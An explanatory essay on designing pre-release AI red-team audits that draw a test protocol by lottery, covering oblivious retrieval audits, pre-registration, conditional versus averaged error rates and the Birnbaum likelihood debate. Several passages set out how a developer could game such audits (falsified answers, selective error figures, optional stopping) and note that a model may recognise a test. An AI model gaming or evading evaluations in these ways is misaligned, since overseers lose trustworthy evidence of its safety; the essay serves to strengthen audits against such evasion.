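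2. The company's system decides every case, and the company commits to the answers with a fingerprint.
3. The auditor secretly retrieves a random subset of the answers and calculates the result from those.

To retrieve an answer, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the position of the answer it wants and zeros everywhere else. The company's computer multiplies its whole database by this list without decrypting it, and only the auditor can read the result. With a one-gibibyte database, a retrieval took about 0.12 seconds.

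In an ordinary audit of 400 cases, split evenly between two groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. If it doesn't know which cases the auditor will examine, it has to change answers throughout the larger set from which they are drawn. The auditor can catch it by including a few cases whose true answers the auditor already knows. In one test on data used to predict reoffending, including 50 such cases raised the calculated chance of catching the company from 68% to 90%. On a data set of hateful posts, where the smaller group was tiny, the chance rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

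These gains depend on how cautious the cheat is. In the calculations, the company in the ordinary audit hides half of its unfairness, while the company in the oblivious audit hides all of it to be more likely to pass. If the second company also hid only half, it would change the same share of answers as the first and be no easier to catch, but it would pass only about half the time. A cheat therefore runs a greater risk of either failing or being exposed in the oblivious audit.

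Nobody seems to have tried the method on a red-team test, but it could suit a menu of fixed questions. The model would answer the questions from all six protocols, the developer would commit to the answers, and the auditor would retrieve only those for the drawn protocol. To protect the hazardous model in version B, the developer would have to falsify answers to three protocols (1, 2 and 3) instead of one.

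This would be worth doing when grading is expensive or the developer wants to limit what the auditor sees. Otherwise, the auditor might as well grade all six. The method does not suit human experts, who choose each attempt after reading the last answer. It also does not stop the model from recognising a test.

More simply, testers can mix some attempts from the other protocols into the drawn one, so that the first day's questions don't reveal which one was drawn, and keep the questions secret until the test begins. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new American programme that evaluates models on blind datasets.

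### What pre-registration adds

The draw decides which protocol testers run, but people can still skew the result while running it. The team in version A did this when it reread its three violations and cleared one. Pre-registration makes this harder to hide, because evaluators deposit their plan in a time-stamped archive before they collect any data, and readers can later compare the plan with what the evaluators did.

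*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out such a process for AI evaluations in six phases, from defining the goals to writing the final report. Evaluators register the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they add the report and explain every departure from the plan. In a lottery, the registered plan would be the document from step 2, which covers every protocol on the menu. If evaluators registered only the drawn protocol after the roll, they would have time to adjust its limit or grading before registering it.

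Carro and colleagues let evaluators depart from the plan if they explain each departure, which suits research better than a pass-or-fail test. A developer could give a good explanation for clearing the third violation, and the model would pass as a result. For a release decision, the plan should specify who settles borderline answers, and that person should not know how many violations testers have counted so far.

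They also say that their process is a poor fit for purely exploratory work and very short timetables. Both are common in red-teaming, where a tester may find something that no protocol anticipated. An auditor shouldn't ignore a serious hazard because it turned up outside the drawn test. One workable rule is that findings from outside the drawn test can block a release but can't reverse a failure. This rule makes the audit stricter than the draw alone and a safe model somewhat more likely to fail, so it has to be in the plan before the draw.

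## Should error rates be computed for the test drawn or for the whole lottery?

Anyone judging a particular model should use the error rate of the test it took. The error rate of the whole lottery is useful for designing the lottery, before the draw. In version A, a 3% model that drew the expert protocol faced only the weaker test, so the relevant error rate is 42%, not the lottery's 21% average.

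Statisticians have disagreed about questions like this since the 1930s, and the argument for averaging error rates over the whole lottery is stronger than it first seems. Both sides usually start from an example in Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958).

### Cox's two instruments

In Cox's example, a researcher wants to know whether a quantity is zero or positive, and can take only one reading. A random device picks one of two instruments with equal probability, and the researcher knows which one was picked. Readings from both instruments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the true value, but one instrument is far less precise. Cox didn't specify numbers, so suppose the standard deviation, a measure of scatter, is 100 units for the imprecise instrument and 1 unit for the precise one, and that the quantity is 100 units if it isn't zero.

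The researcher accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, that is, of declaring the quantity positive when it is zero. A conditional test has a 5% false-alarm rate with each instrument, so the reading must be more than 1.64 standard deviations above zero whichever instrument was drawn. An unconditional test only needs a false-alarm rate that averages 5% over the two instruments. Cox looked for the most powerful such test, the one most likely to detect a positive quantity. Its cut-off is about 1.28 standard deviations for the imprecise instrument and about 5 for the precise one.

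| | Conditional test | Unconditional test |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, imprecise instrument | 164 units | 128 units |
| Cut-off, precise instrument | 1.64 units | 5 units |
| False alarms, imprecise instrument | 5% | 10% |
| False alarms, precise instrument | 5% | almost 0% |
| Average false alarms | 5% | 5% |
| Power, imprecise instrument | 26% | 39% |
| Power, precise instrument | almost 100% | almost 100% |
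| Average power | 63% | 69% |

The unconditional test gains power by taking its false alarms where they do the most good. With the precise instrument, a true value of 100 lies 100 standard deviations above zero. Raising the cut-off from 1.64 to 5 therefore misses practically nothing, and it removes practically all the false alarms. That leaves room for nearly 10% false alarms with the imprecise instrument, where a lower cut-off detects the quantity noticeably more often. (The 5 is approximate, since any cut-off well away from both 0 and 100 works about as well.)

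The most powerful unconditional test can also allow more false alarms in the more informative experiment. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in the textbook chapter *Conditional Inference*, describe two experiments, one reasonably informative and one that can hardly detect anything. The test allows almost no false alarms in the poor experiment and about twice the usual rate in the good one, because extra false alarms in the poor one would add very little power.

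Cox thought this kind of trade made no sense for someone trying to learn from the data in hand, and wrote that the unconditional test is "surely no good" for that purpose. Suppose the imprecise instrument gives a reading of 140. That is 1.4 standard deviations above zero, and readings at least that high turn up 8% of the time when the quantity is zero. The reading is not significant at the 5% level under the conditional test, but it is under the unconditional test. The unconditional test can be more lenient here only because it would hardly ever give a false alarm if the device picked the precise instrument. Cox considered that irrelevant to interpreting a reading from the imprecise one.

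The same trade looks even stranger in confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values. Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, uses the same standard deviations of 100 and 1. The ordinary 95% interval extends 196 units either side of the reading for the imprecise instrument and 1.96 units for the precise one, so the two intervals are 197.96 units long on average. Someone who only needs 95% coverage on average across the two instruments can extend the intervals 164 and 5 units instead. The average length drops to 169 units, but the interval for the imprecise instrument now contains the true value only 90% of the time.

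Fraser imagines a consultant who truthfully advertises shorter 95% intervals than the competition. The consultant gives longer intervals to clients with good instruments and shorter ones to clients with poor instruments. The 95% rate holds across all clients, but the intervals given to clients with poor instruments are wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%.

Another of Fraser's examples goes back to B. L. Welch, who used a similar case in 1939 to argue against conditioning. Two measurements each miss the true value by at most half a unit, with every error in that range equally likely. The closer together the measurements are, the wider the range of true values that could have produced both. The 75% interval with the shortest average length covers that whole range in three-quarters of cases and is empty in the remaining quarter, when the measurements are closest together. It is right exactly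 75% of the time, but anyone who gets an empty interval knows that it is wrong.

### The weak conditionality principle

Cox's conclusion is now called the weak conditionality principle. It applies to a mixture experiment, in which a random device with no bearing on the unknown quantity picks the experiment to run. Once researchers know which experiment produced the data, they should judge the result by that experiment's properties. Mayo (2014) explains in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* that they should do so even if an unconditional assessment would perform better in the long run.

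The principle is weak because it excludes so little. In version A, an auditor who follows it leaves out only the repetitions in which the coin picks the automated protocol, and still computes error rates from what would happen if testers repeated the expert protocol many times on the same model. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that anyone who accepts the principle must give up error rates as a measure of evidence altogether, which Mayo disputes.

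*67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (Mayo, 2025) presents the case for the principle as a joke. A statistician tosses a coin to choose between a scale that is always right and one that is right half the time. The statistician gets the bad scale and knows it, but still claims that the method of weighing is right 75% of the time.

In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) give a less extreme example that is closer to what an AI auditor might do. A researcher tosses a coin to decide whether to send a substance to a laboratory in New York or one in California, and the toss selects California. Berger and Wolpert ask whether the conclusion should take into account that New York might have done the work, and they think the obvious answer is no. An auditor who draws an outside testing firm by lot is in the same position, and few people would think to adjust that firm's results for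 the habits of another firm that never saw the model.

In that example the laboratories seem equally good, so averaging over them would change little. The dispute matters when the tests on a menu differ greatly in strength, so an auditor can avoid much of it by making the protocols similarly informative before the draw, for instance by giving the experts in version A a larger budget.

### What averaging does to version A

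The two protocols in version A differ only in the number of attempts. (Protocols that measure different things need separate treatment.) Suppose testers observe violations in 1% of attempts, half the release limit. That means 20 violations under the 2,000-attempt protocol, or one under the 100-attempt protocol.

The p-value is the chance of seeing this few violations, or fewer, if the model's true violation rate were exactly at the 2% limit. For the automated protocol it is about 0.0003, which is strong evidence that the true rate is below 2%. For the expert protocol it is about 0.40, which is hardly any evidence, because a model right at the limit would do at least as well about two times in five.

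Averaging over the coin gives an error rate of about 0.20 whichever protocol testers ran. That figure hides strong evidence of safety if they ran the automated protocol, and makes the evidence look twice as strong as it is if they ran the expert one. The Chestnut article quotes Cox and Mayo's 2010 objection that averaging makes a researcher lucky enough to draw the precise instrument give up information to rescue one who was not.

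The average also depends on the lottery's odds, which have nothing to do with the test that was run. If the lottery picked the expert protocol only 10% of the time, the average chance of a false pass for the 3% model would fall from 21% to about 4.6%. A developer that drew the expert protocol could then advertise an error rate below 5%, even though the testers made only 100 attempts and the chance of a false pass given those attempts was still 42%. A developer could improve the figure further by persuading the auditor to add more strong protocols to the menu, even if testers never ran them.

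The auditor can average error rates over the whole lottery only if they know its odds. Lehmann and Romano show that if the odds are unknown, a test can guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate only by keeping to 5% in each experiment separately, as the conditional test does. A conditional error rate therefore remains usable when the odds are secret or badly recorded.

### Who has to prove what

Whether a weak test helps or harms the developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. The rule in version A puts it on neither side, since the model passes if the observed share of violations is no higher than 2%. A stricter rule presumes that the model is hazardous and requires the test to show that its rate is below 2%. A more lenient one presumes that it is safe and blocks the release only if the test shows that its rate is above 2%. If "show" means a p-value of at most 0.05, the chances of release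 are these:

| What release requires | Protocol | Model with a 1% rate | Model with a 3% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the rate is below 2% | Automated | 98% | below 0.1% |
| | Expert | 0% | 0% |
| Observed share of 2% or less | Automated | above 99.9% | 0.4% |
| | Expert | 92% | 42% |
| No evidence that the rate is above 2% | Automated | above 99.9% | 13% |
| | Expert | above 99.9% | 92% |

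When the developer has to prove safety, it cannot pass if it draws the expert protocol. Even 100 attempts without a violation would not be enough, because a model with a 2% violation rate gets that result 13% of the time. The model with a 1% rate would almost certainly have passed the automated protocol. A developer that believes in its model would therefore want the more powerful test, and might even offer to pay for more attempts.

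When the auditor has to prove hazard, the same draw favours a developer with a hazardous model. Testers would need at least six violations in 100 attempts to block the release, and the model with a 3% violation rate usually produces fewer. Its chance of release is 92%, against 13% under the automated protocol. This burden of proof therefore gives the developer a strong incentive to keep tests small.

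Averaging the p-values of the two tests harms whichever side has strong evidence from the larger one. With 20 violations in 2,000 attempts, the developer has proved safety under the strict rule, but averaging raises the p-value from 0.0003 to 0.20, which is too high to count as proof. Suppose instead that testers find 60 violations in 2,000 attempts. The p-value, here the chance of at least that many violations at a true rate of 2%, is about 0.002, so the auditor has proved hazard. The same 3% share in 100 attempts would give about 0.32, making the average about 0.16. Under the lenient rule, the model would then go on sale despite strong evidence against it.

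### Inference and decision

Cox wrote that the unconditional test is in order if the aim is to follow a rule with specified long-run properties, but doubted whether those properties are sensible ones to want. This concession rests on a distinction Cox drew earlier in the paper between inference and decision.

A statistical inference, in Cox's sense, is a statement about the world based on data, with a measure of its uncertainty. It leaves out the consequences of being wrong and, normally, what people believed beforehand. A decision about what to do has to take both into account. In Cox's example of two industrial processes, the inference is that process A yields more than process B, with confidence limits for the difference. The company makes a decision if it chooses to treat A as the better process from now on, given how large a difference matters in practice and what it already knew.

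For an audit, the inference might be a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate. If 1% of attempts produce violations, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.5% for the automated protocol and from about 0.03% to 5.4% for the expert protocol. The decision to release the model also depends on how much harm a violation could do, what the predecessor model did, and what benefits are lost if a safe model is withheld. Cox considered it irrational to act without weighing such things, but still thought it useful to establish first what the data show, because people often disagree about prior beliefs and about how bad each outcome would be. A developer and its critics may never agree on how much harm a delay would do, but they can agree that the expert protocol's 100 attempts are consistent with a violation rate anywhere from nearly zero to over 5%.

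A release limit is part of a decision rule, and it makes sense to judge a rule by how often it goes wrong. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson built their theory of testing on this idea, proposing in 1933 rules for behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". On this view, the coin toss that picks the test is part of the rule.

R. A. Fisher, the great opponent of Neyman and Pearson, objected to including the coin toss in the calculation. Lehmann (1993), in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*, quotes his complaint about a similar case, that the throw of a coin had decided the verdict instead of the evidence in the sample. Fisher thought a researcher weighing the evidence ought not to forget this. Lehmann thinks the two theories can work together, because nothing in Neyman and Pearson's approach prevents them from conditioning.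 They only have to say what counts as a repetition of the experiment, since "error rate" and "power" have no definite meaning until they do. A repetition could be another toss of the coin followed by whichever test comes up, or it could be the same test again.

Lehmann would average error rates over the whole lottery in acceptance sampling, where a factory inspects batch after batch and cares about its total number of mistakes. In science, where the circumstances at hand matter, Lehmann would compute them for the test drawn. But no general principle settles every case, and Lehmann regards the lack of clear guidance as a fundamental gap in the theory.

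Lehmann and Romano reach much the same answer. In their example, a fair coin toss chooses between an experiment with a power of 0.3 and one with a power of 0.9, so the power before the toss is 0.6. They ask whether a researcher who draws the weaker experiment should lower the stated power to 0.3. They conclude that this depends on the context and can't be settled within the mathematical model. If the whole procedure will be run many times, as in industry or agriculture, average performance may be what matters. If each repetition concerns a different client, or the repetitions are only hypothetical, conditioning on the experiment drawn seems more appropriate.

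Pre-release testing fits both descriptions. A regulator may run the same lottery for years, but every draw concerns a different model with different users.

### A regulator's rule

Lehmann and Romano also separate the choice of limits for passing from the choice of which error rate to quote afterwards, since the two are easily confused. The limits can be those that work best on average or those that work best for each test. A regulator can have a good reason to use averages when setting limits, but has no good reason to quote the average error rate once the draw is known.

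Suppose a regulator requires developers to prove safety, and will accept a 10% chance of releasing a model whose true violation rate is exactly 2%. If the 10% limit applies to each protocol separately, a model can pass the automated protocol with up to 31 violations, but no model can pass the expert protocol, because a model with a 2% rate has a 13% chance of showing no violations there. A model with a true rate of 1% then passes only if the coin toss selects the automated protocol, so its chance of release is about 50%.

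If the 10% has to hold only on average, the regulator can accept a perfect score from the experts and lower the automated limit slightly, to 30 violations. The 2% model's average chance of release is then about 9.6%, and the 1% model's chance rises to about 68%. This is Cox's trade again, and it seems rather attractive here because many more safe models reach the public and the regulator still keeps its promise about the long run.

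The promise does not hold for the models that drew the expert protocol. Their risk is 13% if they are right at the limit, and the regulator knows which models they are. Telling the public "at most 10%" about one of them would repeat the trick of Fraser's consultant. It would be better to lengthen the test from 100 attempts to 114. A perfect score would then meet the 10% standard by itself, and the 1% model would be released in roughly two cases out of three without any averaging.

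Planning has to use average error rates, because the regulator cannot know before a draw which protocol will come up. Lehmann notes that conditional error rates are not available at that stage. A regulator deciding whether the coin toss in version A is good enough must therefore rely on the average of 21%. If it expects to test 20 models with a 3% rate over the coming years, it should expect about four false passes, and it may decide to drop or enlarge the expert protocol.

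Even a regulator interested only in totals should condition on the draws once they have taken place. If the coin picked the expert protocol for 13 of those 20 models, the expected number of false passes is about 5.5 rather than 4.2. With only a handful of major releases a year, such unlucky runs are common, and it may take decades before a long-run average describes well what happened.

A regulator that records the conditional error rate for each draw can still average those rates to find how well its lottery performs. If it records only the lottery's overall rate of 21% for every model, it can't tell from those figures which models had the weak test.

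### A reader's judgement of one model

A hospital deciding whether to use a newly released model has no interest in the other models that went through the same lottery. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a 3% violation rate, and otherwise believes the rate is 1%. It learns that the model passed under version A's ordinary 2% limit. How far the suspicion should fall depends on what else it knows:

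| What the hospital knows | Suspicion after the pass |
|---|---|
| The model passed the automated protocol | about 0.1% |
| The model passed the expert protocol | about 10% |
| The model passed, but not which protocol it took | about 5% |

The 5% is correct for a hospital that doesn't know which protocol was drawn, and this is the only case in which a reader of a single result should average over the possible protocols. A hospital that knows the expert protocol was drawn but still uses 5% underestimates its remaining risk by half.

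It can be hard to decide where to stop conditioning. If the hospital should condition on the protocol, perhaps it should also condition on which experts took part, or how many of their attempts were in English. Lehmann and Romano acknowledge that it is often unclear what to condition on. Berger and Wolpert think there is no principled place to stop short of the observed data, and they treat this as an objection to conditioning on only part of it. In a protocol lottery, the decision to condition on the draw is at least easy, because the auditor made the draw with a device unconnected to the model, published the odds, and recorded the result before testing began.

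A developer may also be tempted to choose between the two figures after seeing the draw. It could quote the conditional 0.4% if the automated protocol is drawn, but the 21% average instead of the conditional 42% if the expert protocol is drawn. Each figure is defensible, but over many draws the quoted rates for the 3% model would average about 11%, half the true rate of false passes. Berger and Wolpert describe a safeguard that the statistician Jack Kiefer developed in the 1970s. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into groups in advance and commits to quoting the conditional rate for whichever group occurs. In a protocol lottery, the groups are the protocols on the menu, so the auditor can write the 42% and the 0.4% into the plan before the draw.

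## Does conditioning on the draw make error rates irrelevant?

An auditor can condition on the draw and still use error rates, although a well-known theorem seems to rule this out. In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who conditions on the outcome of a random device, and who accepts one other idea that few people dispute, must also accept the likelihood principle. Under that principle, the evidence in the data depends only on how probable the observed data are under each possible violation rate. P-values and confidence levels also depend on results that testers could have got but didn't, so they would not measure evidence if the principle holds.

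When Birnbaum presented the argument in December 1961, the statistician L. J. Savage called it "a landmark in statistics", according to *Birthday of Allan Birnbaum* (2020). Statisticians still disagree about what it proves. The dispute matters most to an auditor when someone asks why the testers stopped when they did.

### Stopping at the tenth violation

Suppose two teams test the same model under a 2% release limit. One plans to make exactly 800 attempts, and the other plans to stop at the tenth violation. Their logs are identical, with ten violations in 800 attempts and the tenth on the last attempt.

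If the true violation rate is θ, the probabilities of ending with ten violations in 800 attempts are

exactly 800 attempts: C(800, 10) × θ¹⁰ × (1 − θ)⁷⁹⁰

stop at the tenth violation: C(799, 9) × θ¹⁰ × (1 − θ)⁷⁹⁰

The second formula has a smaller count because the last attempt has to be a violation, so only the other nine can fall anywhere. Viewed as functions of θ, these are the likelihoods of the two results. The first is 80 times the second at every value of θ, so the two designs agree completely about how well one rate explains the log compared with another. Under the likelihood principle, the two teams therefore have the same evidence. Their p-values differ:

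| | Exactly 800 attempts | Stop at the tenth violation |
|---|---|---|
| Results at least this favourable | Ten violations or fewer | Tenth violation on attempt 800 or later |
| Chance of these at a true rate of 2% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| How much more probable the log is at a 1% rate than at 3% | about 170 times | about 170 times |

If the developer must show at the 5% level that the rate is below 2%, the model goes on sale after the second team's test but not after the first team's.

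Supporters of the likelihood principle find this absurd, because the teams differ only in what they would have done if the violations had come on different attempts. If the lead tester meant to stop at the tenth violation but the manager had booked 800 attempts, it isn't clear which p-value is right.

On the other hand, a developer can use a stopping rule to make a pass more likely. Suppose the developer in version A may stop the expert protocol after 100 attempts if 2% or fewer produce violations, and may otherwise order 100 more and count all 200. The 3% model then passes 47% of the time, compared with 28% if the experts always make 200 attempts. An auditor who looks only at the final log would miss this effect.

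In a more extreme case from Mayo, a researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The average is bound to reach this threshold eventually, even if the true value is zero. If it does so at the 169th measurement, then under the likelihood principle the result is exactly the same evidence as it would be from a planned sample of 169. Cox thought such a case was enough to refute the principle. Berger and Wolpert conclude instead that significance is a poor measure of evidence.

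### One merging step and two conditioning steps

Birnbaum's argument also uses the idea of sufficiency. A summary of the data is sufficient if, given the summary, the probabilities of the remaining details don't depend on the unknown quantity. For example, the number of violations in 100 independent attempts is a sufficient summary for the violation rate. If there were three violations, they are equally likely to have fallen on any three attempts, whether the rate is 1% or 3%. According to the sufficiency principle, two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they have the same sufficient summary.

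A small example illustrates the proof, using numbers from *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) with audit labels added here. A quick test raises an alarm for 10% of safe models and 20% of hazardous ones, and a long test does so for 20% and 40%. Either alarm is twice as probable if the model is hazardous, so the likelihoods are proportional. But the p-value against the claim that the model is safe is 0.10 for the quick test's alarm and 0.20 for the long test's.

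Now imagine that a fair coin picks the test:

| Coin and result | Safe model | Hazardous model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, quick test, alarm | 5% | 10% |
| Heads, quick test, no alarm | 45% | 40% |
| Tails, long test, alarm | 10% | 20% |
| Tails, long test, no alarm | 40% | 30% |

The proof takes three steps:

1. **Conditioning.** An alarm from the quick test carries the same evidence whether a coin picked that test or the auditor simply ran it.
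2. **Merging.** Combine the two alarm rows into one result, "alarm". It has a probability of 15% for a safe model and 30% for a hazardous one. In both cases the quick test accounts for one-third of the alarms, so knowing which test raised the alarm adds nothing about the model. The merged summary is sufficient, and the two alarm rows carry the same evidence.
3. **Conditioning.** An alarm from the long test after tails carries the same evidence as an alarm from the long test run without a coin.

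Together, the steps imply that an alarm from the quick test provides the same evidence as one from the long test, even though the p-values differ. The same steps work for any two results with proportional likelihoods. For the two red teams, a merged result of "ten violations in 800 attempts" would come from the fixed design 80 times out of 81, whatever the violation rate.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so anyone who accepts the likelihood principle is committed to the conditionality and sufficiency principles too. Choosing a test by a fair coin halves the probability of each of its results, so the likelihood stays proportional to what it would be if the test had been run without a draw. Results with the same sufficient summary also have proportional likelihoods.

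The coin toss that chooses between the two teams' designs is hypothetical, so the proof applies even if the teams have never heard of each other. Much of the criticism concerns this hypothetical toss and what happens to it in the merging step.

### Restricting the principles

One response is to let an analyst condition only on something that can be recovered from the shortest sufficient summary of the data (Durbin, 1970, *On Birnbaum's Theorem on the Relation between Sufficiency, Conditionality and Likelihood*). In the example, that summary merges the two alarms, so it does not always show which way the coin fell. The restriction therefore rules out the conditioning steps, and the proof fails.

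Durbin's restriction causes no problem in version A, because results from 100 and 2,000 attempts never have proportional likelihoods, so the shortest summary always shows which protocol was drawn. But if the menu contained both the 800-attempt design and the stop-at-ten design, an auditor following Durbin could not condition on the draw, even after tossing a coin in front of witnesses.

John Kalbfleisch's 1975 restriction suits a lottery better. *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?* (Evans, 2013) summarises it as conditioning on an ancillary statistic only if it is part of how the experiment was set up. A die rolled to choose the test meets this condition, unlike an imaginary coin toss. Kalbfleisch also applied the sufficiency principle only to experiments that are not mixtures. An auditor following both restrictions would therefore condition on the roll before summarising the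 drawn test's results, and would never merge results from different tests.

Critics object that such restrictions seem designed to avoid the conclusion. According to Mayo's *Rejoinder* (2014), Birnbaum instead thought that both restricted versions still implied too much of the likelihood principle to be compatible with standard methods.

### Does the chain hold?

Evans keeps the principles unchanged but questions whether someone who accepts each step must accept the whole chain. The numbers 2 and 6 share a factor greater than 1, and so do 6 and 3, but 2 and 3 do not. Similarly, each step in Birnbaum's proof links two results by sufficiency or conditionality, but neither principle directly links the first result to the last. Evans argues that the theorem needs the extra premise that the analyst accepts every link such chains create.

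Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, reply that Birnbaum's notation already includes this premise. Birnbaum wrote the evidence from an experiment and its result as the value of a function, and two values that both equal a third also equal each other. Carrying the same evidence seems to work this way, although sharing a factor does not. To reject the chain, a critic has to explain how two results can each carry the same evidence as a third but not the same evidence as each other.

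Mayo objects that the meaning of "the evidence" changes partway through the proof. In the example, the p-value for an alarm in the whole coin-toss experiment is 0.15, whichever test raised it, so the merging step correctly treats the two alarms alike. But conditioning on the test drawn replaces 0.15 with 0.10 for the quick test or 0.20 for the long one, so the two alarms no longer have the same p-value. Mayo concludes that the argument either relies on contradictory instructions or assumes from the start that such differences don't matter, which would make it circular.

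Dawid (2014) and Bjørnstad (2014) each replied in a piece called *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*. Dawid argued that Mayo's conditionality principle was not Birnbaum's, which Mayo denied. Bjørnstad argued that merging only gives two results the same label, so it does not make one team's evidence depend on a test it never ran. Any label would do. In an example with three successes in 12 trials, the label could be the proportion, 3/12, which either design can produce by itself.

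Peña and Berger say the disagreement arises because Mayo applies the sufficiency principle to the output of a statistical method, such as the 0.15, but the conditionality principle to the conclusion a person finally draws. If both principles apply to the final conclusion, someone who reports 0.10 for one alarm and 0.20 for the other has already broken the sufficiency principle, because the two alarms share a sufficient summary.

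This seems logically right, but it leaves Mayo's position more defensible than it may sound. A frequentist, who judges methods by their long-run error rates, can refuse to merge results from different tests, but must then admit that sufficiency, in the broad form Birnbaum used, is not as harmless as it looks.

In *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle*, Gandenberger gives a proof meant to get round proposals to restrict Birnbaum's premises. Gandenberger also defends such proofs against the charge that they are fallacious, but warns against using them as arguments against frequentist methods. In *U-PHIL* (Gandenberger and Hennig, 2013), Gandenberger suggests that a frequentist could accept Birnbaum's conclusion about evidence and still defend methods that control error rates. Bjørnstad, writing from the likelihood side, argues that the principle concerns what the actual data show, and that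 a method's performance in repeated use still matters when choosing one. A supporter of the principle can therefore still use the 42% and 0.4% in version A to decide which protocols belong on the menu.

### Birnbaum changes sides

Birnbaum at first accepted the likelihood principle, but by 1968 he thought it plausible only when the unknown quantity has just two possible values, both fixed in advance. He objected that in other cases it allowed interpretations that would be seriously misleading with high probability.

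In the two-value case, the likelihood itself limits how often it can mislead. Suppose the only possible violation rates are 1% and 3%. A 3% model then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever producing a log that is 20 times as probable at 1% as at 3%, however the testers decide when to stop. This limit no longer holds if the analyst can choose which values to compare after seeing the data. The researcher in Mayo's example stops when the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero. At that point the data are almost seven times as probable at the best-fitting value as at zero. The researcher is certain to reach that point eventually even if the true value is zero, and could get a larger ratio by waiting longer.

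Birnbaum later blamed his broad version of conditionality for what he called "the monster of the likelihood axiom". He proposed the "confidence concept" in its place, under which a measure of evidence is plausible only if it seldom indicates strong evidence for a false hypothesis over a true one, and indicates strong evidence for the true one much more often. This makes error rates part of the meaning of evidence again. He never developed the concept into a full theory, and *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) concludes that he had largely despaired of finding a fully satisfactory one.

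### What the computer has checked

In September 2026 Lincovil Curivil and Patriota published a version of the theorem for experiments with finitely many possible results and finitely many values of the unknown. With help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they had verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They prove that a statistical procedure, which can be anything from an estimate to a p-value, treats all results linked by conditioning alike if and only if it treats all results with proportional likelihoods alike. A standard kind of p-value meets the weaker requirement of sufficiency but neither of these two requirements.

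Evans had already argued that conditioning alone was enough. The Lean proof links any two results with proportional likelihoods by four conditioning steps and no merging. For the quick test, the construction adds two artificial results, P and Q:

| Result | Safe model | Hazardous model |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1/30 | 2/30 |
| No alarm | 9/30 | 8/30 |
| P | 14/30 | 13/30 |
| Q | 6/30 | 7/30 |

The event "alarm or no alarm" has a probability of 1/3 for both safe and hazardous models, so whether it happens is ancillary, and conditioning on it gives back the quick test. The event "alarm or P" has a probability of 1/2 for both, so whether it happens is also ancillary. Conditioning on this second event gives a new experiment, in which an alarm has a probability of 1/15 for a safe model and 2/15 for a hazardous one. A similar table for the long test leads to the same new experiment. Two conditioning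 steps from each side therefore connect the quick test's alarm to the long test's alarm.

In the example, an auditor who accepts this version of conditionality must be willing to condition on "alarm or P", even though no die or coin decided it. Conditioning on different ancillary statistics can also give different error rates for the same data. In one of Evans's examples, the same estimate is right half the time given one ancillary statistic and a third of the time given the other.

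*On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (Evans and Frangakis, 2022) would rule out such cases by allowing conditioning only on an ancillary statistic that stays ancillary when the probabilities of any other ancillary statistic change. Both groupings in the table fail this test because they overlap in "alarm", whose probability depends on the model. The coin in version A passes because there is no competing ancillary statistic.

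The Lean proof shows that the theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't show whether those definitions describe evidence correctly. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota say the open question is whether an analyst who conditions is committed to a single evidence function that takes equal values before and after conditioning. Some statisticians have proposed that conditioning improves an analysis instead of leaving its evidence unchanged. On that view, an auditor could move from the lottery to the test that was run, but not back. Birnbaum's proof needs both directions, because it goes from one test to the imaginary lottery and then to the other test.

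### What an auditor has to accept

An auditor who conditions on a physical die roll needs to assume much less than Birnbaum did. The roll happened, everyone knows the result, and the auditor only has to leave out the tests that nobody ran. Cox and Mayo accept this and keep error rates for the test that was drawn. Kalbfleisch did the same, and meant his restriction to separate real draws from imaginary ones. In version A, Durbin's rule and Evans and Frangakis's rule give the same answer, though Durbin's does not do so for every menu.

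Berger and Wolpert also condition on the roll, but they argue that the same reasons support ignoring results nobody observed. On their view, even the conditional 42% in version A would not measure the evidence in a finished test. Someone who agrees with them should instead compare how probable the log is at different violation rates.

People who care only about the long-run performance of a fixed rule may reject the first step as well, for the same reason as in Cox's example of two instruments. In Peña and Berger's example of a factory with two gauges, conditioning on the gauge used would cut the chance of detecting a faulty production line from 69.4% to 64.6%.

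Whichever of these views the auditor takes, the written plan should fix the stopping rule for every protocol on the menu before the draw, and the report should state the rule along with the numbers of attempts and violations. Readers who think the stopping rule matters can then calculate the right p-value, and others can work from the counts.

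## What if the tests on the menu measure different things?

A single draw then shows how the model performs on one protocol but reveals very little about the others. In Cox's example both instruments measured the same quantity, so the researcher could ignore the unused one. An auditor who wants to know how a model stands up to several kinds of attack can't ignore the unused protocols, because they test some of those attacks.

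### Three violation rates for one model

In version C of the running example, the menu again has six protocols, but each now gives a violation rate instead of a certain pass or fail. The model's true rates are these:

| Protocol | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% | 8.8% |

An auditor might want to estimate any of three quantities, and they lead to different decisions:

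| Estimand | Value in version C | Under a 2% release limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate under the protocol drawn | 0.2% to 8.8%, depending on the draw | Passes in five draws out of six |
| Average over the menu | 2.0% | Passes, with nothing to spare |
| Worst rate on the menu | 8.8% | Fails |

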